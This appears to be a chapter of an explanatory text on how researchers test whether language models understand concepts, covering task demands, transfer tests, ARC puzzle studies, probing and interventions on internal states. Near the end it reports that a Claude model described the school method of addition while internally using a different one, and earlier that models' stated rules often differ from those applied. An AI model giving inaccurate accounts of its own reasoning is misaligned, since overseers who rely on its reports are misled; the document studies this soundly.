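The code experiment weakens the case that GPT-4 failed because it lacks analogical ability, since the model mostly stopped failing when it had help with counting. The experiment is less convincing evidence that GPT-4 has the ability, because the help also made the problems more familiar. A better test would provide the relation between letters without the numbers, for instance by listing the letter that follows each one. If GPT-4 still failed, trouble with counting would be an unlikely explanation. The result would apply only to GPT-4, and newer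 models would need their own tests.

### Competence and performance

The dispute depends on a distinction that linguists and psychologists make between competence, what someone knows or can do in principle, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A child may know that Sally has a false belief but answer wrongly because they misunderstand the question. Psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands, and they are the auxiliary demands that affected several of the studies of definitions and human tests.

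Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured these demands by testing the same ability in two ways. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the high-demand version, the model had to write the price of the coat. In the low-demand version, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer, $1.50, and to the tempting wrong answer, $3. They used a similar comparison for number grids like those in the experiment with the moved gap.

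In the high-demand version of a grammar task, the model must say which of two sentences is more grammatical, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The low-demand version compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Like a young child, a model could favour the correct sentence without being able to answer a question about grammar.

Hu and Frank call the difference in accuracy the demand gap:

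$$\text{demand gap} = A_{\text{low demand}} - A_{\text{high demand}}$$

The gap was larger for models that were smaller or had less training. A small model's failure is therefore weaker evidence of missing competence than the same failure by a large model.

Guessing can also produce a demand gap. A model that knows nothing about chairs and coats would be right about half the time when choosing between two prices, but almost never when writing one itself. An evaluator should correct for guessing before treating the whole gap as hidden competence. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both versions offer two options.

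Hu and Frank stress that lowering a test's demands is different from simply making it easier. Replacing a confusing story with a plain sum lowers the demands of an arithmetic test by removing something other than arithmetic, while using smaller numbers makes the test easier by removing some of the arithmetic itself. In a test of strict dominance, presenting the payoffs in sentences removes only the table reading, but telling the model to compare Ana's payoffs separately for each of Ben's choices does part of the task for it.

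A model's defender can always suggest that some auxiliary demand caused its failure. To support that explanation, they should name the demand and show that the model fails at it separately, as Webb and colleagues did with the distance between letters. They should also show that the model succeeds once the demand is removed. The counting explanation passed both tests, although it is unclear whether code removed too much. The suggestion that models fail the flower story because they cannot picture the room has passed neither test.

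### When the results count for or against understanding

A failure on an altered task counts against understanding if the model did well on the original task and passed a check on the new rule. The altered task should also be about as easy as the original for people who know the concept, and the evaluator should have ruled out the most likely auxiliary demands as the cause of the failure. The evaluator can do this with a control question that has the same demands but doesn't involve the concept. For example, if a model misjudges strict dominance in large tables, the evaluator can ask it to read out particular payoffs from the same tables. A model that reads them all correctly and still misjudges strict dominance probably has a problem with the concept.

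Wrong answers can help show why a model failed. If a model adds 27 and 35 in base 9 and gets 62 instead of 63, it probably added in base 10. An answer of 64 looks more like a slip. In the café game with costs, a model that keeps choosing the strategy with the bigger numbers is following the old rule, while one whose mistakes are scattered may be making random errors.

Even a clear failure on an altered task may count only against the broader claim. GPT-4 could add two-digit numbers in base 10 but did worse in base 9. The claim that it could add in base 10 still holds, but an evaluator who claimed that it understood addition would have to explain the drop.

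Robustness is evidence of understanding to the extent that a rival explanation predicted failure. If a model correctly answers a hundred rewordings of a question, that is strong evidence that it is not relying on memorised wording, but no evidence against a habit that gives the right answer to all of them. Edits that change the correct answer are more informative if the evaluator gives credit only when the model gets both the original and the edited question right. A model that always gives the same answer then scores zero.

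The alterations also have to be new to the model, because a published rule change can become part of the next model's training data. For strict dominance, this problem is easy to avoid because a program can generate any number of new games with their correct answers. The evaluator could include ties, games with no strictly dominant strategy and games in which the numbers are costs. If a model handles all of these about as well as the ordinary games, memorisation, the largest-payoff cue and confusion with weak dominance become poor explanations of its success. However, these questions are all still recognisably about game theory, so they don't test whether the model would use the concept in a situation that isn't presented as a game.

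## Transfer to new cases and domains

Transfer means that a model keeps using a concept correctly when the vocabulary, format, domain or kind of task changes. Testing whether a model can transfer the concept of strict dominance requires questions that don't look like game theory.

Psychologists call transfer near when the new case closely resembles the ones in which someone learned the concept, and far when the cases share little except the concept. Replacing the cafés with airlines tests near transfer. Asking whether a farmer should pay for a weather forecast tests much farther transfer, although the answer can depend on the same comparison of payoffs. The distance also depends on what the learner has already seen, which is hard to know for a language model.

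A correct answer to a far question could still come from general ability. Researchers who study human learning therefore compare people who have learned the concept with people who have not, and measure

$$T = A_{\text{taught}} - A_{\text{untaught}}$$

where both accuracies are on the new task. Researchers can do the same with models they train themselves. They can't do it with a released model and strict dominance, because there is no copy of the model that lacks the concept.

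### Showing that a case is new

A model may have seen a supposedly new case in training, and companies rarely disclose all their training data. Evaluators can use questions written after training ended, but this shows only that the wording is new. An exam question from 2026 may repeat one from 1990 with different names, and a model with a search tool can look up either.

Writing test cases from scratch is safer than reusing published ones, which a model may have seen in training. Many researchers test abstract reasoning with ARC, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) made 50 new puzzles by hand because OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly trained on ARC's public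 training puzzles.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles based on ConceptARC, a 2023 set covering 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and checked the new puzzles by hand. Eight models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The models may have seen the old puzzles in training, but the new ones may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the answer appears as coloured stripes laid over the original grid, while the old ones usually had separate bars. Testing people on both sets would help separate these explanations.

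An evaluator can go further and invent a concept. Suppose a strategy is "brindled" if it has a higher payoff than each alternative against all but one of the other player's choices. The evaluator explains this to a model using games, then asks which of several bus routes is brindled. The evaluator also asks a copy of the model that never saw the explanation, to measure how well it does by guessing, and can then calculate $T$. The definition has to be new as well as the word, because the model may already know the idea under another name.

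New cases can still be similar to familiar ones. For example, a program can generate a million café games that no model has seen, and all of them would test near transfer.

### A test for strict dominance without games

Suppose a market gardener has to order one of three varieties of tomato before knowing what the summer will be like. The model reads the expected profits per bed, in pounds, in ordinary sentences. They are set out here as a table:

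| | Wet summer | Average summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amber** | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| **Beacon** | 55 | 70 | 45 |
| **Coral** | 40 | 72 | 30 |

The variety Amber earns the most in every kind of summer. The model has to say whether an accurate forecast could be worth paying for before ordering, and whether a neighbour who plants Beacon could earn as much per bed as one who plants Amber. Neither question asks which variety is best. The evaluator then changes one number at a time.

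| Change | Could a forecast be worth paying for? | Could Beacon do as well as Amber? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Coral earns 90 in an average summer | Yes | No |
| Beacon earns 50 in a dry summer | No | Yes |

The second row detects a model that relies on the largest-payoff cue, and the third detects one that confuses strict with weak dominance. The story doesn't say how likely each summer is, so the model cannot answer by calculating average profits and has to work out that no forecast could change the best choice.

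Some people would object that choosing a crop variety under uncertain weather does not test strict dominance, because strict dominance is defined in terms of other players' actions and the weather is not a player. An evaluator should decide before the test whether understanding the concept includes recognising the same relation when there is no opponent. Asking which variety earns most in a dry summer can serve as a control question.

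### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC tests transfer across tasks. For example, one puzzle about "inside and outside" may require recolouring whatever is in a box, while another requires deleting it. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap in accuracy between GPT-4 and people on these puzzles. By 2025, at least one model had closed that gap.

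In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had found the rules the puzzles' designers intended. They asked the models to write down the rule along with each answer, then sorted the rules into intended ones, unintended ones that still fitted the examples, and wrong ones. The models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour, and could run code. The human results came from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as pictures.

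| | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude wrote a rule that found the least frequent numbers, put them in order and returned the second smallest. The rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it depended on which number happened to stand for which colour. Renumbering the colours would be a simple test of near transfer, and the rule would probably fail it. Beger and colleagues report that preliminary experiments on ARC itself suggest models rely too much on the usual numbering.

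The human figure is uncertain because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those people had an intended rule in mind, people gave a correct answer with an intended rule on about 68% of the puzzles. If none did, the figure is about 54%, roughly the same as o3's 55%. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since people who write carelessly may still have the right idea. But people never saw the numbers, so they could not have used shortcuts that depended on them.

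A model may not have used the rule it states. Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. A match is stronger evidence that the model used the stated rule when the answer is wrong than when it is right, because the intended rule and the unintended one both predict the right answer. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's stated rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

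In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small model invented words by example, such as one that made it answer in a single sentence. They then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word with the model's description. For the single-sentence word, the description worked as well as the word. For a word that made the model say "like" more often, the description produced only about a third of the intended effect. A similar check might help evaluators test a stated rule. They could give the rule to a fresh copy of the model, without the original examples, and see whether the copy gives the same answers on new grids.

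When models worked from pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. Gemini stated that rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but gave a correct grid for only 5.8%. This was partly because models misjudged the size of the grids, and judging size is an auxiliary demand of the task.

*ConceptARC at Scale* had ten test grids for each puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of all grids. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles and all ten for 23%. If it had either fully grasped each rule or missed it completely, both of those figures would have been about 63%. Some of the failures may be slips, since one wrong cell made the whole grid wrong.

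*PotARCin* tests models on five uses of a puzzle's rule besides producing the output grid. The model must write a program that applies the rule, judge five examples, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output grid to an input. On ARC's public puzzles, five models produced the correct output grid 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

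Those last figures look worse than they are, partly because a model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. The new puzzles were also probably harder than the public ones. The team kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the output grid, but did not have people do the other five tests.

Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with its other answers about the same rule. When the program was correct but the other answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. They take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but the figure was bound to be low because a fully correct program can never agree with a wrong answer. A more informative figure would be how often a model that writes a correct program fails the other tests.

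### From predicting orbits to calculating forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested transfer in a model they had trained themselves, so they knew exactly what it had seen. In their example from the history of astronomy, Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits and could predict their positions, while Newton's laws explained the orbits and also applied to many other problems. The researchers trained a network of the same general type as a language model on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with $R^2$ above 0.9999.

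They then gave it a new task, predicting the gravitational force between a planet and the sun. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, the researchers gave the model the correct force at 1% of the points on each orbit and trained it further. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test on simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. Across five samples of systems it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all.

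A weakness of the larger test is that the model could not have worked out a planet's mass from its positions, because that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training. Another program recovered Newton's law, but it had the true masses. The test on our solar system largely avoids the problem, because the researchers rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the planet's mass no longer mattered. The model's poor results there are better evidence that it had not learned to use Newton's law.

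In a second experiment, training on one task did help with others. A network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello could then be trained to identify which colour had more pieces, with 95.6% accuracy. The same network without the Othello training reached 75.4%, so $T$ is about 20 points. Yet when similar networks had to reconstruct the whole board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves, because they had kept the information needed to choose moves but lost some of the rest.

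Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the training setup for the orbit model's failure. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for nearby places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added some noise and limited the model's input to the last two positions. Its internal states then contained accurate information about the force. With 100 positions, the model was more Kepler-like: it tracked the shape of the ellipse instead, and it predicted orbits better. Liu and colleagues expect the Newton-like, two-position model to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not repeat the test of transfer to forces.

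Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to predict the other 440 force values. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can presumably state Newton's law, but they were not told that the values were forces. The test therefore measured whether they would recognise that the law applied, which is harder than using it when asked.

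### Facts learned in one direction

Some studies of transfer test only whether a model can use a fact in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but 0.1% of the time when it gave the name and asked for the description. Models did reverse such facts easily when the prompt contained them.

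The reversal curse result describes models that are now outdated, but researchers have since learned more about its cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, a controlled study from January 2026, attributes the failures to the order in which models read and predict words, and finds that the models did understand inverse relations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports removing much of the problem by adding suitable examples to the training data. The failure was therefore mostly one of retrieval, and an evaluator would have been wrong to conclude from it that GPT-3 did not understand what "is" means.

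A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still lack a single, reusable idea of that fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. On one set of invented facts, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to about 100%. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two different facts, which suggests that the models had stored them separately.

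A reversal test is also fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this is not always the case. For example, every strictly dominant strategy is also weakly dominant, but a weakly dominant strategy need not be strictly dominant, so a model that reversed the first claim would be making a mistake.

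### People also transfer poorly

Defenders of language models can fairly reply that people often fail to transfer what they know. In experiments from the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also damage the healthy tissue around it. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about a tenth of people thought of this unaided. Others had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. About three in ten of them found the solution, and the share rose to about three quarters when the researchers told them the story might help.

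So $T$ was about 20 points without the hint and about 65 points with it. Most people could apply the idea but did not notice that it was relevant. An evaluator should therefore run far transfer tests both with and without a hint, such as telling the model that an idea from game theory may help with the tomatoes. If the hint fixes its answers, the model can use strict dominance but doesn't always recognise where it applies. If the model still fails, and can read the profits correctly, the problem is more likely to be its grasp of the concept.

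The experiments also suggest that far transfer without a hint is too strict a requirement for understanding, unless the evaluator accepts that most students who pass an exam on strict dominance don't understand it. Failures of near transfer still count against understanding, because people who know how to find the middle colour in a row would still find it if the colours were numbered differently.

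### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

In 2026, AI systems solved previously unsolved problems, which is better proof of novelty than any evaluator could arrange. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates to 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). The conjecture is that a certain kind of polynomial formula never sends two points to the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* gives the counterexample, a formula that sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, which readers can check by hand.

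In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with its size. Lance Fortnow reports OpenAI's refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, which *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes as a way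 to reduce repeated checking by hand.

These systems cannot have retrieved the answers, because no answers had been published. Nor were they only repeating what specialists believed, since many results in computer science had assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. The computer checks also rule out proofs that merely sound convincing. These results are evidence against the view that language models can only reproduce solutions from their training text.

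A new result may draw on recent work by other people. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster had posted about related progress with Alpöge only hours earlier, and that this work built on a programme two other mathematicians had started. In *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, Kahn (2026) wrote of "troubling questions" about how OpenAI had done it. To judge how far a system transferred its knowledge, an evaluator needs to know which related ideas it had already seen. Relying on earlier work does not make the solution less correct, and human mathematicians do it too.

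It also matters which system deserves the credit. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. By contrast, Anthropic says an internal model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. Neither result shows what a smaller model from the same company can do, or what the same model can do without a proof checker.

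A proof is evidence only about the system's grasp of the concepts it uses, in the ways it uses them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be strong evidence that a system can work with prime numbers, but it would not show whether the system understands opportunity cost. Performance can be uneven even within one narrow field. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right for "center" and 33% for "count". A system might likewise prove new theorems about games and still tell the gardener to pay for a forecast that could not change the order.

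## Evidence from inside the model

If a model answers that the gardener should not pay for a forecast, it may have compared the tomato varieties in each kind of summer, or it may just tend to advise against extra spending. Asking more questions can make the second explanation less likely. Researchers can also look for the comparison in the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

A language model turns each word or part of a word in a text into a long list of numbers, then recalculates the list in a series of layers. Llama-3-8B, an openly available model, uses lists of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers. The list at a particular layer is called an internal state, written $h$.

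A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from these states. To look for strict dominance, an evaluator could show a model several thousand café games, record its state at the end of each one, and label each game by whether advertising is strictly dominant for Ana. A linear probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that advertising is strictly dominant, and $b$ is a constant. The term $w \cdot h$ is the sum of the numbers in the state, each multiplied by a weight. The evaluator sets the weights using some of the games and measures accuracy on the rest. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of possible states, and $p$ rises as the state moves along it.

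If the probe classifies 95% of new games correctly, the states contain information about strict dominance. This is weak evidence that the model has the concept, because a probe can reach that accuracy in several ways even if the model lacks it.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

The states might only preserve the payoffs, leaving the probe to do the comparing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from states that preserve the whole input. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they invented control tasks. Their main example was labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A language model has no reason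 to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

The table shows results for three probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
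| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was barely better than the linear probe at the real task, but much better at memorising random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo.

Another remedy is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang replaced the layers in which ELMo takes account of context with untrained ones, and a linear probe for parts of speech still scored 96.3%, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word will usually be right. Selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, so the probe seems to have relied less on recognising individual words when it used the trained layer. The small difference in accuracy may therefore understate what ELMo had learned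 about parts of speech.

Some researchers have criticized selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are trivial and unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task was substantially lower with a random model than with a trained one, so this accuracy depends on the model's states as well as on the probe. Researchers still use selectivity, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) presents it as the baseline for judging a probe.

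The random labels in a control task for strict dominance have to depend on something that recurs across games, such as the first payoff in the table. If the evaluator gave each game its own random label, every probe would score about 50% on new games, however well it memorised, and selectivity would look excellent.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used a control with this weakness. They trained linear probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven open models. They had GPT-4o write pairs of examples with the same structure, one with the concept and one without, to keep the probes from relying on wording. In one pair for ambition, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah needs the followers to see something. The ambition probe reached about 92% on the last layer of Llama-3-8B.

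When the researchers trained probes on randomised labels and tested them on the real ones, accuracy fell to about 50%. They took this as evidence that the probes themselves were not learning the concepts. But any probe would fail that test, because nothing in its training connects the examples with the right labels. In a more informative control, they compressed each state to 80 numbers, which left the probe little capacity to learn anything complicated. It still scored between 80% and 88% on the three layers they report.

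They also averaged the embeddings of the words in each example, taken before the model's first layer. A probe trained on these averages detected ambition 87% of the time, so most of the original probe's success on short texts required only a list of the words.

Abdelwahab and colleagues then tracked each concept through 50 stories of 32 sentences, with the concept present in only two sentences per story. On average, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 in the ambitious sentences and fell below it in the others. A probe on the average of all the words so far did not show this pattern, and the researchers conclude that the model does more than list words. That comparison is unfair to the simpler method, because an average over a whole story dilutes any single sentence. Averaging only the words of the current sentence might have worked nearly as well as averaging did on the short texts.

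### Probes for neighbouring concepts

A probe may also find a direction that tracks something correlated with the concept. If the evaluator chose the games carelessly, for example, the probe might detect the largest payoff and still score 95%.

To check which concept a probe tracks, the evaluator can train separate probes for neighbouring concepts, called discriminant probes, and compare them on games where one concept applies and the other doesn't. If the strict dominance probe gives a high probability when there is a tie, it is probably tracking weak dominance. HANS uses the same idea to test a model rather than a probe.

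A series of experiments with the board game Othello shows how easily a probe can target the wrong concept. The experiments are old and used small models, but their method still matters. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style network on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves such as A4. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Leaving a quarter of all possible games out of the training raised this to only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised the games.

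Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% on the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. The trained network therefore seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

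Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from black or white to whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. A linear probe was then right up to 99.6% of the time. To get from ownership to colour, a probe has to combine who owns the disc with whose turn it is, in a way that the larger probe could but a linear probe can't. So the network did keep track of the board, but in terms of "mine" and "yours", while the first researchers had been probing for a closely related concept, colour.

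Later work suggests that the result wasn't limited to one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

### When a state represents something

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system can carry a lot of information about something without representing it. Its example is smoke, which carries information about fire but has no concept of fire. To represent something, a system also has to use the state that carries the information in a way that depends on what the state is about.

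Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for saying that a model's states represent a property. The states must carry information about the property, which a successful probe can establish. The model must use that information to do its task. And the states must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might say this happened because BERT treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb, but that explanation only makes sense if BERT has a state that can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

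*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same conditions to a network whose task involves judging whether two faces have the same expression. If the state for "same expression" is active when the expressions differ, that error helps explain the network's wrong answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but drops the third. It argues that representing or misrepresenting a property doesn't by itself explain success or failure, so the test for representation need not include the possibility of error.

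The third condition gives an evaluator something useful to check, whether or not it belongs in a definition. Suppose a model wrongly classifies advertising as strictly dominant in a game with a tie. If the internal state that usually tracks strict dominance is also wrong, the error arose while the model was computing the answer. If that state is right, the model may have lost the information later, perhaps because of the required reply format.

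### Erasing a direction

To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher can make an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's internal state. One kind of intervention erases the direction that a probe found. The researcher subtracts from the state whatever part of it lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Suppose each state had only two numbers, with $h = (5, 0)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $w \cdot h = 3$ and $w \cdot w = 1$, so the new state is $h' = (5 - 1.8,\ 0 - 2.4) = (3.2, -2.4)$. Now $w \cdot h' = 0$, so the probe gives the same output for every game.

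The same information may lie along other directions. The researcher therefore trains a new probe on the altered states, erases its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model then continues its computation from the altered state. If it was using the information, it should get worse at judging strict dominance but still report particular payoffs correctly. As a check, the researcher can erase the same number of random directions, which should do much less harm.

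Harding explains why the results of erasing information from a model can be hard to interpret. In the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT prefers "waves" to "wave" for the missing word. If a researcher erases the information that "man" is singular, BERT should lose this preference. But the change might also damage information about which noun goes with the verb, and that alone could remove the preference. Conversely, if the rest of the model uses the information in a way that the researcher's probes don't cover, erasing the directions those probes found may have no effect, even though the model uses the information.

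Both problems affected the unit tests that Lovering and Pavlick built from Fodor's conditions for concepts. Their 2022 experiments are also dated, and they used image models. Each picture belonged to one of 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", and each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the output of each of five models, some to name the class and others to detect the layout, shape or edge.

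The models passed three of the four tests: grounding, reuse and modularity. For grounding, they labelled about 98% of ordinary pictures correctly. For reuse, the researchers trained a probe for a property such as "vertical" on some classes and applied it to classes it had not seen. The probe scored around 75% after training on a single class for each layout, and higher after training on a wider range. For modularity, the researchers erased one property and checked whether the others survived. After they erased layout, probes could no longer detect it but could usually still detect shape and edge. This also works as a discriminant test, because it shows that the direction for layout is largely separate from those for shape and edge.

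The last test checked whether the properties caused the labels. Without layout information, the classifier should have been unable to separate classes that differ only in layout. It still separated them far better than chance, and all five models failed the test.

Lovering and Pavlick could not tell whether the models or the method had failed. They had erased only the most prominent direction, and the classifier may have used another to identify the layout. When they erased more directions, performance got worse for every property, including the ones they were trying to preserve. The models may also have had a separate representation of each class, such as "vertical oval", which the classifier could use without relying on "vertical" and "oval". The researchers had also added the classifier themselves, so the test did not show how the image models would have used the information.

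### Editing and swapping states

An intervention can also replace information instead of removing it, which allows a more precise prediction. In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's states until their probe classified one disc as the other colour, then checked whether the network's moves were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the state.

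Researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted moves that were wrongly included or left out. Without any intervention, the predictions had 2.72 errors on average. Adding the direction reduced this to 0.10. The network used the board state to choose its moves, which the probes alone could not have shown.

However, the model did not always need the full board. From about the middle of a game, it often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where the complete board could be read correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have had simpler methods for late positions, when nearly every empty square is a legal move. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to have used more than one mechanism.

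Swapping takes the replacement state from another input. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model uses three steps to judge whether advertising is strictly dominant for Ana: it compares her payoffs if Ben advertises, compares them if he does not, and answers yes only if advertising gives her the higher payoff in both cases. The evaluator picks two games, and in each of them advertising gives her the higher payoff in only one case.

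| | Ana's payoffs if Ben advertises | Ana's payoffs if Ben does not | Is advertising strictly dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game A** | 3 for advertising, 1 for not | 5 for advertising, 7 for not | No |
| **Game B** | 1 for advertising, 3 for not | 7 for advertising, 5 for not | No |

The evaluator runs the model on game B and records the state that is supposed to hold the result of the second comparison. The evaluator then runs the model on game A and replaces the state at the same point with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, advertising now wins both comparisons and the model should answer yes. Since the model answers no to each game on its own, the swap can't have produced a yes by copying over the answer to game B. The share of swaps in which the model gives the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

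Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is. When researchers replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer became Sacramento. If the model had only memorised the answer to the whole question, it would have no separate step for the state, and we would not expect the swap to produce Sacramento.

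### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same research examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the size of the sum, while a parallel path worked out that the last digit must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

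The model's explanation described a correct way to add the numbers, but the model had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately. If so, an evaluator can't treat a model's account of its method as evidence that it used that method.

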